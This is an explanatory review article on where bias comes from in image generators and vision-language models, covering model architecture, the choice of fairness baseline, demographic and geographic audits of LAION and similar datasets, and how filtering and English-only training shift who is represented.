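# Sources of Bias in Large Multimodal Models: Training Data, Architecture and Cultural Misrepresentation

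## What is a multimodal model, and what counts as bias in one?

A large multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often text and images. The two main families are image generators and vision-language models. Image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen, take a written request, called a prompt, and produce a picture. Vision-language models take a picture and some text, usually a question about the picture, and answer in text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists design and education among the uses of image generators, and healthcare and robotics among those of vision-language models.

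Both families learn largely from image–text pairs (pictures and their accompanying words), which developers collect from the web by the hundreds of millions. The models also pick up patterns common on the web. A generator given the prompt "a CEO" has to choose a face, a sex and a skin colour, and its choices follow a pattern over many images. Researchers call such a pattern bias when it favours some groups over others or ties a group to a role.

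### How the two families work

Many systems in both families contain CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a close relative of it. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector (a long list of numbers). Training uses large batches of image–text pairs and adjusts both encoders until each image's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. After training, the closeness of two vectors serves as a score for how well a caption fits an image. No step in training checks whether an association is accurate or fair. If captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, the vector for "nurse" ends up near the vectors for pictures of women.

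The dominant type of image generator is the diffusion model. During training, the developers cover a picture in random noise, a little at a time, until nothing of it is left. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write one such step as

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + σ_t · ε, with α_t = 1 − σ_t²

where x_{t−1} is the picture before the step, ε is fresh noise and σ_t sets how much of it goes in. The network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture. To make a new image, a procedure called the sampler starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise, over and over. The original method took about a thousand steps, and later samplers manage with as few as 20. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that steer every step, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how hard they steer. Because each run starts from different noise, the same prompt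 gives a different picture each time. This is what makes it possible to speak of a generator's "share of women": one generates a hundred doctors and counts.

A vision-language model joins an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. The language model produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the answer depends both on the picture and on what the language model's training made probable.

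Some current systems both understand and generate images within one model. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three designs. Autoregressive systems such as Chameleon and Emu3 split an image into tokens and predict these one after another, as they do with words. Transfusion and BAGEL use a single network for text and images but produce the image by diffusion. In OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image, a vision-language model processes the prompt and passes its internal vectors to a separate diffusion model. According to *DiFuse* (2026), information in most of these systems still flows mainly from the part that understands to the part that generates. An association in the understanding part can therefore affect the image in any of the three designs.

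The leading companies use these terms sparingly to describe their products. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, in contrast to the earlier DALL·E 3. Heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI has also called GPT-4o's image generator autoregressive. Google calls the family behind its image models "natively multimodal" in both Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and the model card for a lighter version, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does not name an architecture. Most of the detailed research on bias uses open diffusion models like Stable Diffusion, and it is hard to know from outside how much of it applies to these newer products.

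### One photograph on its way into a model

A hospital's website might show a photograph of a woman in a white coat, with the description "Doctor with patient on the ward" in the page's code. This description is called alt text, and most web-scraped datasets use it as the image's caption.

Skews can enter image-text pairs before any engineer handles them. Some hospitals and some countries put far more pictures online than others. Alt text can also introduce a skew. If its writers add "female" when the doctor is a woman but add nothing when the doctor is a man, the word "doctor" on its own becomes more associated with men.

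Developers then filter the data. The makers of LAION, a family of public datasets used to train many open models, used CLIP to remove pairs whose picture and alt text matched poorly. Commercial developers also filter their data. OpenAI, for example, describes filters for quality, personal information and sexual or otherwise harmful content. A filter that gives lower scores to pictures of one group, or flags them more often, removes more of that group's pictures even if no one decided to exclude them.

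If the hospital photograph passes the filter, it is used in training. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) calls the text encoder the first entry point for bias in a generator. Developers often reuse an existing encoder unchanged, so if its vector for "doctor" is close to its vectors for men, every later stage works with that vector. If the encoder is CLIP and CLIP also filtered the training data, its associations affect the generator twice.

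In pretraining, the main and longest phase, the generator learns to imitate the distribution of its training images. Smith and colleagues argue that it often goes further and defaults to the most probable kind of person for a given word. They also suspect the autoencoder, which compresses images so that diffusion needs less computing. It may discard details that are rare in the data, such as particular skin tones or cultural objects, which the decoder cannot recover. This is a weaker claim than the one about text encoders. Roos and colleagues, however, could raise or lower the bias of the output by changing only the sampler's settings, with the trained network held fixed.

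Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Google DeepMind lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" for its image model. In the latter, developers reward outputs that raters or an automatic critic score highly, so the raters' taste can influence what the model produces.

Finally, a user types "a photo of a doctor". The prompt leaves sex, age and ethnicity open, so something in the system has to fill them in, and that may be a component other than the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and web search to develop a basic prompt before the final image appears. A skew can enter during that rewriting, and also during the safety checks. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025)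 tested 13 commercial generators on 75 job prompts. Amazon's Titan refused nine of them, all from the 25 prompts about male-dominated jobs, and most of the nine concerned figures of authority.

A vision-language model processes the photograph in much the same way, but the skew appears in the text it writes. For the woman in the white coat, it might write "nurse".

### Four kinds of bias

*Unequal representation* means that some groups appear more often than others when the prompt doesn't specify a group. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, generated images for 30 occupations, mostly with versions of Stable Diffusion. For high-status roles such as doctor and CEO, more than two-thirds of the people had light skin, and dark skin was largely absent.

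*Stereotyped association* links a group to a role, trait or setting that the user did not ask for. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin. Counting how often each group appears does not always reveal this kind of bias, because a set of images could be half women and still show every woman assisting a man. Bias also varies with image format. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators on photos, storyboards and comics. Among the proprietary models, 25.9% of the photos were biased on average. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, where several characters act across several panels. An audit that uses only single portraits will therefore tend to miss some of this bias.

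*Unequal accuracy* means that the model does its job less well for one group than for another. One of the cases in Smith and colleagues' survey is a generator that gave white torsos Black limbs, contrary to the prompt. Yang and colleagues offer a formal version, which they state for language models but which fits here too. Let S be a score for the quality of an output, f the model, and X_A and X_B prompts about groups A and B. The model is fair between the groups, on that score, if

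E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))]

that is, if the average score is the same for both. The definition is only as good as S. A score that itself works badly for dark-skinned faces could report equality where there is none.

*Cultural misrepresentation* concerns how a model depicts a culture's people, places, objects and customs. For example, an image generator might dress every "Japanese family at breakfast" in kimonos. The people are Japanese and the kimono is a real garment, but the images misrepresent how Japanese families usually dress at breakfast. Recognizing the error requires knowledge of the culture. This kind of error can also occur in images without people, such as a picture of a street or a plate of food.

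Researchers have studied these problems much more in image generators than in vision-language models. Yang and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2025 and found that most research on fairness in vision-language models dealt with hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture, and that social bias had received little attention.

### Biased compared with what

Whether a group's 10% share of images is biased depends on what it is compared with. Studies use three baselines: equal shares for each group, each group's share of the real population, and its share of the training data. These baselines often lead to different conclusions about the same images.

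In an invented occupation, women make up 40% of workers, 25% of the people in the training images for that occupation, and 10% of the people in the model's output. The first column of the table shows this case. The other two show what would follow if the same model, with the same data, had produced 25% or 40% women.

| Baseline | Output 10% women | Output 25% women | Output 40% women |
|---|---|---|---|
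| Equal shares (50%) | 40 points too low | 25 points too low | 10 points too low |
| Population (40%) | 30 points too low | 15 points too low | Match |
| Training data (25%) | 15 points too low | Match | 15 points higher than the data |

If women make up 25% of the output, the model matches its training data but under-represents women by the other two standards. At 40%, it matches the workforce and corrects a skew in its data, but falls short of equal shares. At 10%, it falls short of every baseline, by 15 to 40 points depending on which is used. The 40-point gap consists of 10 points between equal shares and the real workforce, 15 between the workforce and the data, and 15 between the data and the output. Only the last 15 points are bias amplification in the strict sense, meaning that the output is more skewed than the training data. Roos and colleagues warn that many reports of "amplification"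 compare output with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether the model strengthened the skew in its data or copied it.

Contreras compared the share of men in AI-generated images of workers with US labour statistics. Contreras works at Aymara, whose tool scored the images, though a human rater agreed with the tool on 135 of 140 images. In male-dominated jobs, 93.0% of the images showed men, against an average of 81.1% in the workforce. The figures were 68.3% and 49.8% for jobs without a strong stereotype, and 22.5% and 17.0% for female-dominated jobs. Contreras concludes that the generators exaggerate occupational stereotypes. That is true of male-dominated jobs, but in female-dominated jobs the images contained slightly more men than the workforce, not fewer as the paper's text says, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. The three comparisons fit a general tilt towards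 men better.

Individual models change places depending on the yardstick. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its images overall, which is close to equal shares. Yet it drew men in 96% of the male-dominated jobs and 4% of the female-dominated ones, and it exaggerated the imbalance in US labour data more than any other model, by about 44%. Amazon's Nova Canvas came out best on equal shares, with 64% men in the male-dominated jobs. Someone who wanted pictures that match the workforce would count that as 17 points too few. (Gen-4's overall figure rests on 75 images, and each figure for a single group of jobs on about 25, so small differences between models mean little.)

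Training data is the hardest baseline for outsiders to use. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* reports that Google withheld the specifics of the training data for one of its 2026 image models. OpenAI names only broad categories of sources. For such systems, nobody outside the company can tell how much of a skew the model added to what was already in the data.

### Where a skew comes from, and what the picture should show

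Where a skew comes from is a factual question. Researchers can investigate it by counting the women in a dataset, or by changing a sampler setting or swapping an encoder and observing the effect. Developers can use the answer to decide where to intervene. Roos and colleagues point out that developers need to work on the data if the model copied the skew from it, and on training and sampling if the model added the skew.

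Measurement can't settle what the output ought to look like, because that is an ethical question. Smith and colleagues use "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the standard it is judged against. Nizam and Davis build the same distinction into software. They do not claim to know which target is right, so their system lets the user choose one, which may be equal shares, published statistics or some other mix. The system then rewrites the prompt to suit the target and measures how far the images depart from it.

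One argument for equal shares is that workforce figures may reflect past exclusion. Another comes from user studies, cited by Smith and colleagues, in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. The same finding can support population shares, because viewers who see equal numbers everywhere may form a false idea of the world. Yang and colleagues add that an even mix could distort the facts in images of historical events and news. But population shares depend on which population is used. In Contreras's data, the male-dominated jobs were 81.1% male in the United States and 84.5% male worldwide, and a user in Lagos may have neither figure in mind. For some prompts, such as "a happy person", Nizam and Davis's system finds no statistics and by default divides the images equally among six skin types from a dermatological scale, about 16.7% each, which is as much a choice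 as any other split.

After choosing a target, researchers must still decide how close to it a model has to come. Smith and colleagues found that most studies measure the distance to an ideal without setting a tolerance, so no model can pass or fail. Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi were an early exception. They compared generated images with US workforce statistics and allowed a margin of five percentage points either way, and 8 of 43 occupations fell within it.

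## Who appears in web-scraped training data, and how are they described?

The training data of the leading commercial models are not public, so researchers who want to know who appears in such data mostly study LAION's datasets. Each dataset is a list of links to images with their alt text, which LAION took from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. LAION-400M (2021) has about 414 million image–text pairs, and LAION-5B (2022) has 5.85 billion.

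The first audits looked for offensive material. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into the search page for LAION-400M in the month of its release. "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" all returned pictures from pornographic sites. The search page ran on CLIP, which could have been at fault, so they also searched the captions directly. Of the 37,769 captions with the word "Latina", 28% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or the web address. The figure was 34% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16% for "nun". (The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", so some of these matches were probably harmless.)

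Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech detector over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second. At the second rate, the English part of LAION-5B would contain roughly eight million flagged captions. The researchers suspected that the rate was higher because the larger crawl included worse pages or because LAION had loosened its filter. They also found hateful captions attached to inoffensive pictures, which a filter that checks only the image will miss.

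### Labelling 200 million people

Those audits could reveal little about who was in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) aimed to label every person they could detect in the whole dataset. They used a copy downloaded in September 2022, when about 91% of the links still worked.

The detection program YOLO11 first drew a box around each person it detected, which gave 277 million boxes. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had a person the program had missed. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels do not reliably agree with human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

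Three vision-language models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA) each labelled gender in a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. "Mixed" meant that a box contained people of different genders. The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used 80% of them to train a smaller classifier to label the full dataset. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, since boxes on which three models agree tend to be easier to label. On two other datasets, labelled by people, it scored 95% and 90%.

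Race and ethnicity needed an extra step because some groups are rare in the data. The researchers searched the captions for country names and related words to find about a million candidates for each of seven groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each group, they took 25,000 boxes that all three models had placed in it, then added 25,000 that all three had labeled unclear. The resulting classifier scored 87.4% on held-out boxes.

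Two people then labelled 648 images by hand, and the researchers compared their answers with the classifier's. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of images on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 images and would agree on 20 by chance. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

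For race and ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.638 between a human and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other. The disagreements were also over much the same distinctions: among White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian ones. For gender, the classifier never labelled someone male when the annotators had answered female, or the reverse. When the person was mostly hidden and the annotators had answered "unclear", it sometimes chose a gender based on the clothes.

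The labels therefore match fairly well how people judge others by appearance. They don't record how the people in the photographs identify, and they leave out non-binary people altogether, as Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge. Results for the small groups also need some caution. The classifier learned from equal numbers of each group but then labelled data in which White people are far more common, so mislabelling even a small share of them as Middle Eastern could add many errors to that group.

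### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the boxes were labeled male and 35% female. Excluding the mixed and unclear boxes, the male share is about 55%.

About 28% of the boxes were labeled White, roughly four times as many as were labeled Black, the next largest group. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each appeared in only a small fraction. Race or ethnicity was unclear in more than half of the boxes, often because the person was turned away, blurred or half covered, so more than 56% of the boxes that did get a racial or ethnic label were White. Stricter rules for accepting a label raised the White share further.

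Girrbach and colleagues repeated the count on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a similar mix, with somewhat more White people. Google gathered CC12M with its own crawlers rather than from Common Crawl, so the imbalance is not limited to one archive. This makes a similar skew more likely in closed web-scraped datasets, although companies may also license photographs, or filter and rebalance what they collect.

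### The words around them

A group can be common in a dataset and still appear mostly in unflattering company. To test for this, Girrbach and colleagues picked 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest", and retrieved every image with one of them in its caption. They set aside images in which the gender or ethnicity was mixed or unclear. For each group they then calculated

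Δ = (share of the crime-captioned images) / (share of the whole dataset) − 1

A Δ of +100% means the group's share doubles. Δ was +57% for men, +51% for people labelled Black and +206% for people labelled Middle Eastern, or about three times their usual share. Latino (+19%), Southeast Asian (+20%) and South Asian people (+13%) were moderately over-represented. White and East Asian people were under-represented, both at −22%.

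These are relative changes, and the groups differ greatly in size. A 206% increase would take a group from 2% of the images to about 6%, while a 22% decrease would take a group from 56% to about 44%. So White people may well remain the largest group in images with crime-related captions.

The word list is also rough. It includes "battery", which can refer to a phone part rather than assault, and "prosecution", which may accompany a photograph of a lawyer. This noise does not obviously explain why the Middle Eastern share triples. More worryingly, the classifier may have used clothing or surroundings to judge ethnicity, as it sometimes did for gender. A man in a war zone would then be more likely to be labelled "Middle Eastern", and the labelling would create part of the association with violence.

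The general tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. The researchers scored it with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary and a set of rules to rate text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and left out captions that scored exactly zero. Of the remaining captions, 33% were negative for images of men and 21% for images of women, and the average scores were 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Captions for Middle Eastern people were the most negative of any group. 40% of them were negative, and their average score was 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people. A sentiment classifier trained on labelled examples confirmed the difference between men and women.

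Captions for images of women were positive in tone on average, but they scored higher on hatefulness, targeting and aggression when Girrbach and colleagues applied the hate-speech detector from the 2023 audit. The detector's training focused on hatred of women and immigrants, so it may miss abuse aimed at men. It also gave many of its highest scores to sexual content. Even so, the result fits what the first audit found on the search page in 2021.

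### One caption for everyone in the picture

Suppose a news site captions a photograph "Suspect arrested after protest". The picture shows the suspect, two police officers and several people walking past. A reader knows that the word "suspect" belongs to one of them, but a model such as CLIP has no such information in training. Its training, which matches each picture with its own caption, has two halves. For a batch of N pairs, the first is to make this quantity small:

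L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(v_i · u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · u_j / τ) ]

In this formula, v_i is the vector for picture i, u_i is the vector for its caption, and τ sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. The other half is the same with pictures and captions swapped. Each vector represents a whole picture or a whole caption, and no term links a particular word to a particular person, so training associates everything visible in the picture, including passers-by, with the word "suspect" in the caption.

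The bystanders in crime photographs often look different from the people in other photographs, so a model can learn to associate their appearance with crime. For example, photographs captioned with the word "terrorist" may show soldiers, mourners and victims in the same few countries, all of whom share features that the model can pick up. If bystanders looked like the people in all other photographs, some of these associations should cancel out given enough data.

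Only 17% of the images with people in them show both men and women, so most of their captions are paired with only one gender. Girrbach and colleagues argue that this gives models ample opportunity to learn gendered associations. They also found that simple counts of such pairings predict much of the gender bias in models trained on the data. The same ambiguity affects their crime figures, which count a man in a crime-captioned image the same way whether he is the thief, the detective or the victim.

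### Topics tied to each group

Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3 write a new description of each person. They drew a red frame around the person and told the model to describe only that person, in objective language. They then looked for topics that came up unusually often for each of the 14 combinations of two genders and the seven racial and ethnic labels.

Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a group i and a topic t,

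PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) · P(t)) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability that a description includes both the group and the topic, and the bottom is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. If a group appears in 3% of descriptions and basketball in 1%, they would appear together in 0.03% by chance. If they appear together in 0.12%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. A PMI of zero means no association. PMI does not measure how common a topic is, so a topic that appears in very few of a group's pictures can still have the highest PMI for that group.

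The descriptions do not come with topics attached. The researchers turned each description into a vector and used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a vector down into a small number of active features, each of which tends to stand for a recurring theme. They matched every feature to the five nearest of 2,392 topic names, taken from lists made by Google and by the news industry. Adding up over the features F_j gives the joint probability:

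P(i, t) = Σ_j P(i | F_j) · P(t | F_j) · P(F_j)

This assumes that group and topic are independent once the feature is known. The analysis combines 24 autoencoders to make the result less dependent on any one of them. The table lists some of the subjects with the strongest associations.

| Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
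| East Asian | Anime and comics, video games, martial arts | Anime and comics, Chinese culture, pets and dolls |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer and rugby | Motorcycle racing, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | Cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
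| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | Markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | Ice hockey, ageing, management | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Girrbach and colleagues used country names to find training examples for the ethnicity classifier, so some associations, such as the "South Asian" label with cricket and Bollywood, were close to inevitable. The associations of Middle Eastern men with weapons and Black women with poverty are harder to dismiss, and they are consistent with the crime and sentiment results. The researchers also argue that White people are associated with generic topics because they are the default in the data. Pregnancy and ageing fit that explanation, but ice hockey and beauty pageants are not generic topics.

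The method produces some odd results. "Curling" and "volcanic eruption" both rank near the top for Black women, and the researchers could not explain why "volcanic eruption" does. The descriptions may also reflect InternVL3's own bias. Crime words occur in only 0.1% to 0.3% of them, but nearly three times as often for men as for women, and twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for White people. Pictures of Middle Eastern people often do show armed conflict, so it is difficult to say how much of that difference comes from the model.

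### More languages, similar faces

An obvious remedy for a narrow dataset is to collect captions in more languages. LAION-5B can be used to test this because it has one part with 2.3 billion image-text pairs in English and another with 2.2 billion in more than a hundred other languages. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) compared the people in the two parts, using the cleaned version that LAION released in 2024 after removing links to potentially illegal material.

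They drew about half a million links from each part, but fewer than half led to the original image. A face detector then found 37,331 sufficiently large faces in the English part and 42,571 in the multilingual part. Two existing classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race.

The two parts had nearly the same demographics. Adults between 20 and 39 were heavily over-represented in both. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces, consistent with their share of labelled boxes in LAION-400M. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. The multilingual part had slightly more older people and racial variety, but also a higher share of men.

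The gap between the two classifiers is a better guide to the uncertainty than the researchers' margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only sampling error. DeepFace's reported accuracy on race is 68%. FairFace does better, but its accuracy drops from 93.7% for White faces to 75.4% for all others. The comparison between the English and multilingual parts is more reliable than any single percentage, because the same classifiers made the same kinds of mistakes on both.

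With the two parts combined, women were over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones. The dividing line was age 30 by FairFace's estimates and 40 by DeepFace's. A third program classified facial expressions, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues scored how strongly each expression was associated with a gender. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association and 1 means as much overlap as the sizes of the two groups allow. It was 0.42 for men and anger, and 0.19 for women and happiness. The expression program is right only about two-thirds of the time on its own test set, and it may itself be more likely to label a man's face as angry.

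The extra languages changed so little partly because of which languages they were. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the dataset, lists Russian at 10.6% of the multilingual part, French at 7.4%, and German and Spanish at 6.6% each. Together with Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish and Norwegian, these languages of European origin make up about 47%. Chinese accounts for 6.3% and Japanese for 5.7%. Norwegian, with about five million speakers, is on the list of the most common languages, but Arabic and Hindi are not.

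A caption is usually in the language of the web page's readers, but the person in the picture may come from somewhere else. A Polish review of a Hollywood film has a Polish caption and a photograph of an American actor. A shop that sells the same jacket in 12 countries can translate the description for each country and keep the same photograph of the person wearing it.

Choosing captions in particular languages changes which places are represented. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Images Come From?* that South America accounted for 26.4% of the places in LAION's Spanish captions, compared with 1.8% in the English ones, though Europe still had the largest share in Spanish, at 40.9%. In the Japanese captions, Japan was the most common country.

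### Where the pictures come from

LAION's paper on the dataset, *LAION-5B* (2022), includes a standard questionnaire for documenting data. One question is whether the sample is representative, with geographic coverage as the example. LAION's answer gives the number of images it took from Common Crawl but does not mention geography.

Basu and colleagues tried to identify which countries appear in images from the English part of the cleaned LAION-5B, DataComp and CC12M. They chose 20 everyday items, including houses, roads, kitchens, beaches and wedding dresses, and sampled up to a million captions per item from each dataset. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted any place names. The researchers looked these up in a geographical database and gave the matches back to the model, which used them to identify the country. This last step is needed because "Cambridge" may be in England or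 Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" may be an animal. A separate classifier removed images that did not show the chosen item.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that could be linked to a location, compared with 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America. In the LAION data, 15 countries accounted for 77.2%. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three datasets.

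A country's total GDP predicts its place in this ranking far better than its population does. In the LAION data, the correlation was 0.84 with total GDP, 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users. So the number of Africans online doesn't fully explain the shortage of African pictures.

Some countries have more beaches than others, so equal numbers of beach pictures from every country would be an odd target. Basu and colleagues therefore also compared the images of eight of the things with real-world statistics. They called a country under-represented if its share of the images was less than two-thirds of its real share. By that standard, 33.8% of countries were under-represented on average, often including Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti. The United States was consistently over-represented.

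Girrbach and colleagues had also ranked countries, and their ranking seems to contradict this one because they counted only the names of countries and the matching adjectives. In LAION-400M they found China mentioned most often, in 1.78 million captions, followed by France, the United States and India. The United Kingdom came eleventh. Their method assigns no country to a caption such as "Chicago skyline at night", and Americans writing for other Americans seldom add "USA". Simple matching against a full list of place names has the opposite fault of assigning countries where it shouldn't. In a test on 57,000 captions, Basu and colleagues found that only 24% of the countries it produced were correct, compared with 97% for their own method.

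The simpler count also measured how often people appear in the images, which the other study does not cover. Only about 24% of the images with "China" in the caption contained a detectable person, compared with 36% for the United States and 38% for India. A country's name can therefore be common in captions even if its people appear much less often in the images.

More than half of the captions in all three datasets name no place. In the LAION data, the share with no place named is 20% for flags, 67% for cars and 83% for kitchens. If Americans are the most likely to omit the country, the true American share is higher than the figures suggest.

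A country can also have more images than another but less variety among them. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.54 on average, between the number of images of a country and how varied they were. Norway has more images than Mexico in the LAION data, but they are less varied and largely show mountains, views and bridges. The captions for Mexico cover a wider range of subjects, including police, the state and migrants.

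## How do filtering and captioning change who is in the data?

Developers discard most of the image–text pairs they collect before training, and many rewrite the captions of those they keep. LAION-5B, for example, was filtered from about 50 billion pairs, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* Any of the usual steps can change who appears in the data: a language filter, a check that picture and caption match, a score for visual appeal, a filter for sexual or violent content and, increasingly, new captions from a vision-language model.

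The arithmetic is simple. Take an invented collection with 500 pictures of group A and 500 of group B, and a filter that keeps every picture above some threshold. If 60% of A's pictures and 40% of B's pass, 300 and 200 remain, and B's share falls from 50% to 40%. If B had only 300 of the 1,000 pictures to begin with, 120 would remain next to 420 of A's, and its share would fall from 30% to 22%. In general,

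(A : B after) = (A : B before) × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

The ratio of the pass rates here is 1.5. Pass rates of 6% and 4% would skew the groups' shares as much as 60% and 40%, because the ratio is the same. When filters are applied in sequence, their ratios multiply, so a second filter with the same pass rates would leave B with 31% of a collection that started out evenly split.

### Matching pictures to captions

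Developers have good reason to filter. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home page images had no alt text and 10.9% of those with alt text had something useless, such as the word "blank". Developers commonly drop image-text pairs whose CLIP score falls below a threshold, which LAION set at 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways to filter data, keeps the top 30%. Its developers chose this cut-off based on the accuracy of the resulting models, without regard to who was in the pictures.

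Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's procedure on 12.8 million unfiltered pairs, which left 3.84 million. They ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample of 100,000 pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Men's share rose only from about 59% to 62%, because the pass rates for men and women differed by just 3.8 percentage points.

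The results for race are less tidy. Hong and colleagues matched each face to the most similar faces, by CLIP's own vectors, in a photo database whose subjects had stated their race. Pictures matched to Black faces passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian ones, so the filter did not simply favour the White majority. (CLIP did both the filtering and the matching here, which makes this result harder to interpret.)

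Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions that mentioned women had a high pass rate, 61%, even though pictures of women passed slightly less often than pictures of men. This is possible because many pictures of women have captions that don't mention a woman. The filter also affected which words appeared alongside mentions of men or women. Captions with "career" or "technology" passed more often if they mentioned men, and captions with "queen" passed more often if they mentioned women.

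Language made the largest difference. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed, which would raise their share to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch and French came next, and pictures from websites with non-Western country domains tended to have the lowest pass rates. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, which Hong and colleagues could not check at scale, so these results don't prove that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it.

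### Keeping only English

Many developers go further and drop every caption that isn't in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects accuracy. They trained SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, on three versions of a Google dataset: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and the same worldwide pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version to allow for chance, using 10 billion pairs for each model. The table gives the average accuracy.

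| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Country of a photo, after 25 examples per country (GeoDE) | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| Standard object test, mostly Western photos (ImageNet) | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. For household objects, the average gain from worldwide data was small, but it was larger for poor households. The English-only model was right on 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 points for the translated version.

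Dominguez-Catena and colleagues similarly found that the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B had nearly the same mix of faces. An English filter seems to remove places, buildings and household goods more than it changes the kinds of people shown.

The last row of the table helps explain why English-only training became standard, because it scores best on the tests that developers usually report. Pouget and colleagues found a partial solution. Models that began training on the translated worldwide data and finished on English data reached 45% to 46% on landmarks and lost nothing on ImageNet. Models trained in the opposite order did much better on landmarks but scored about two points lower on ImageNet. Another option is to translate the captions before applying the matching filter. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that the benefit held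 across different filtering networks.

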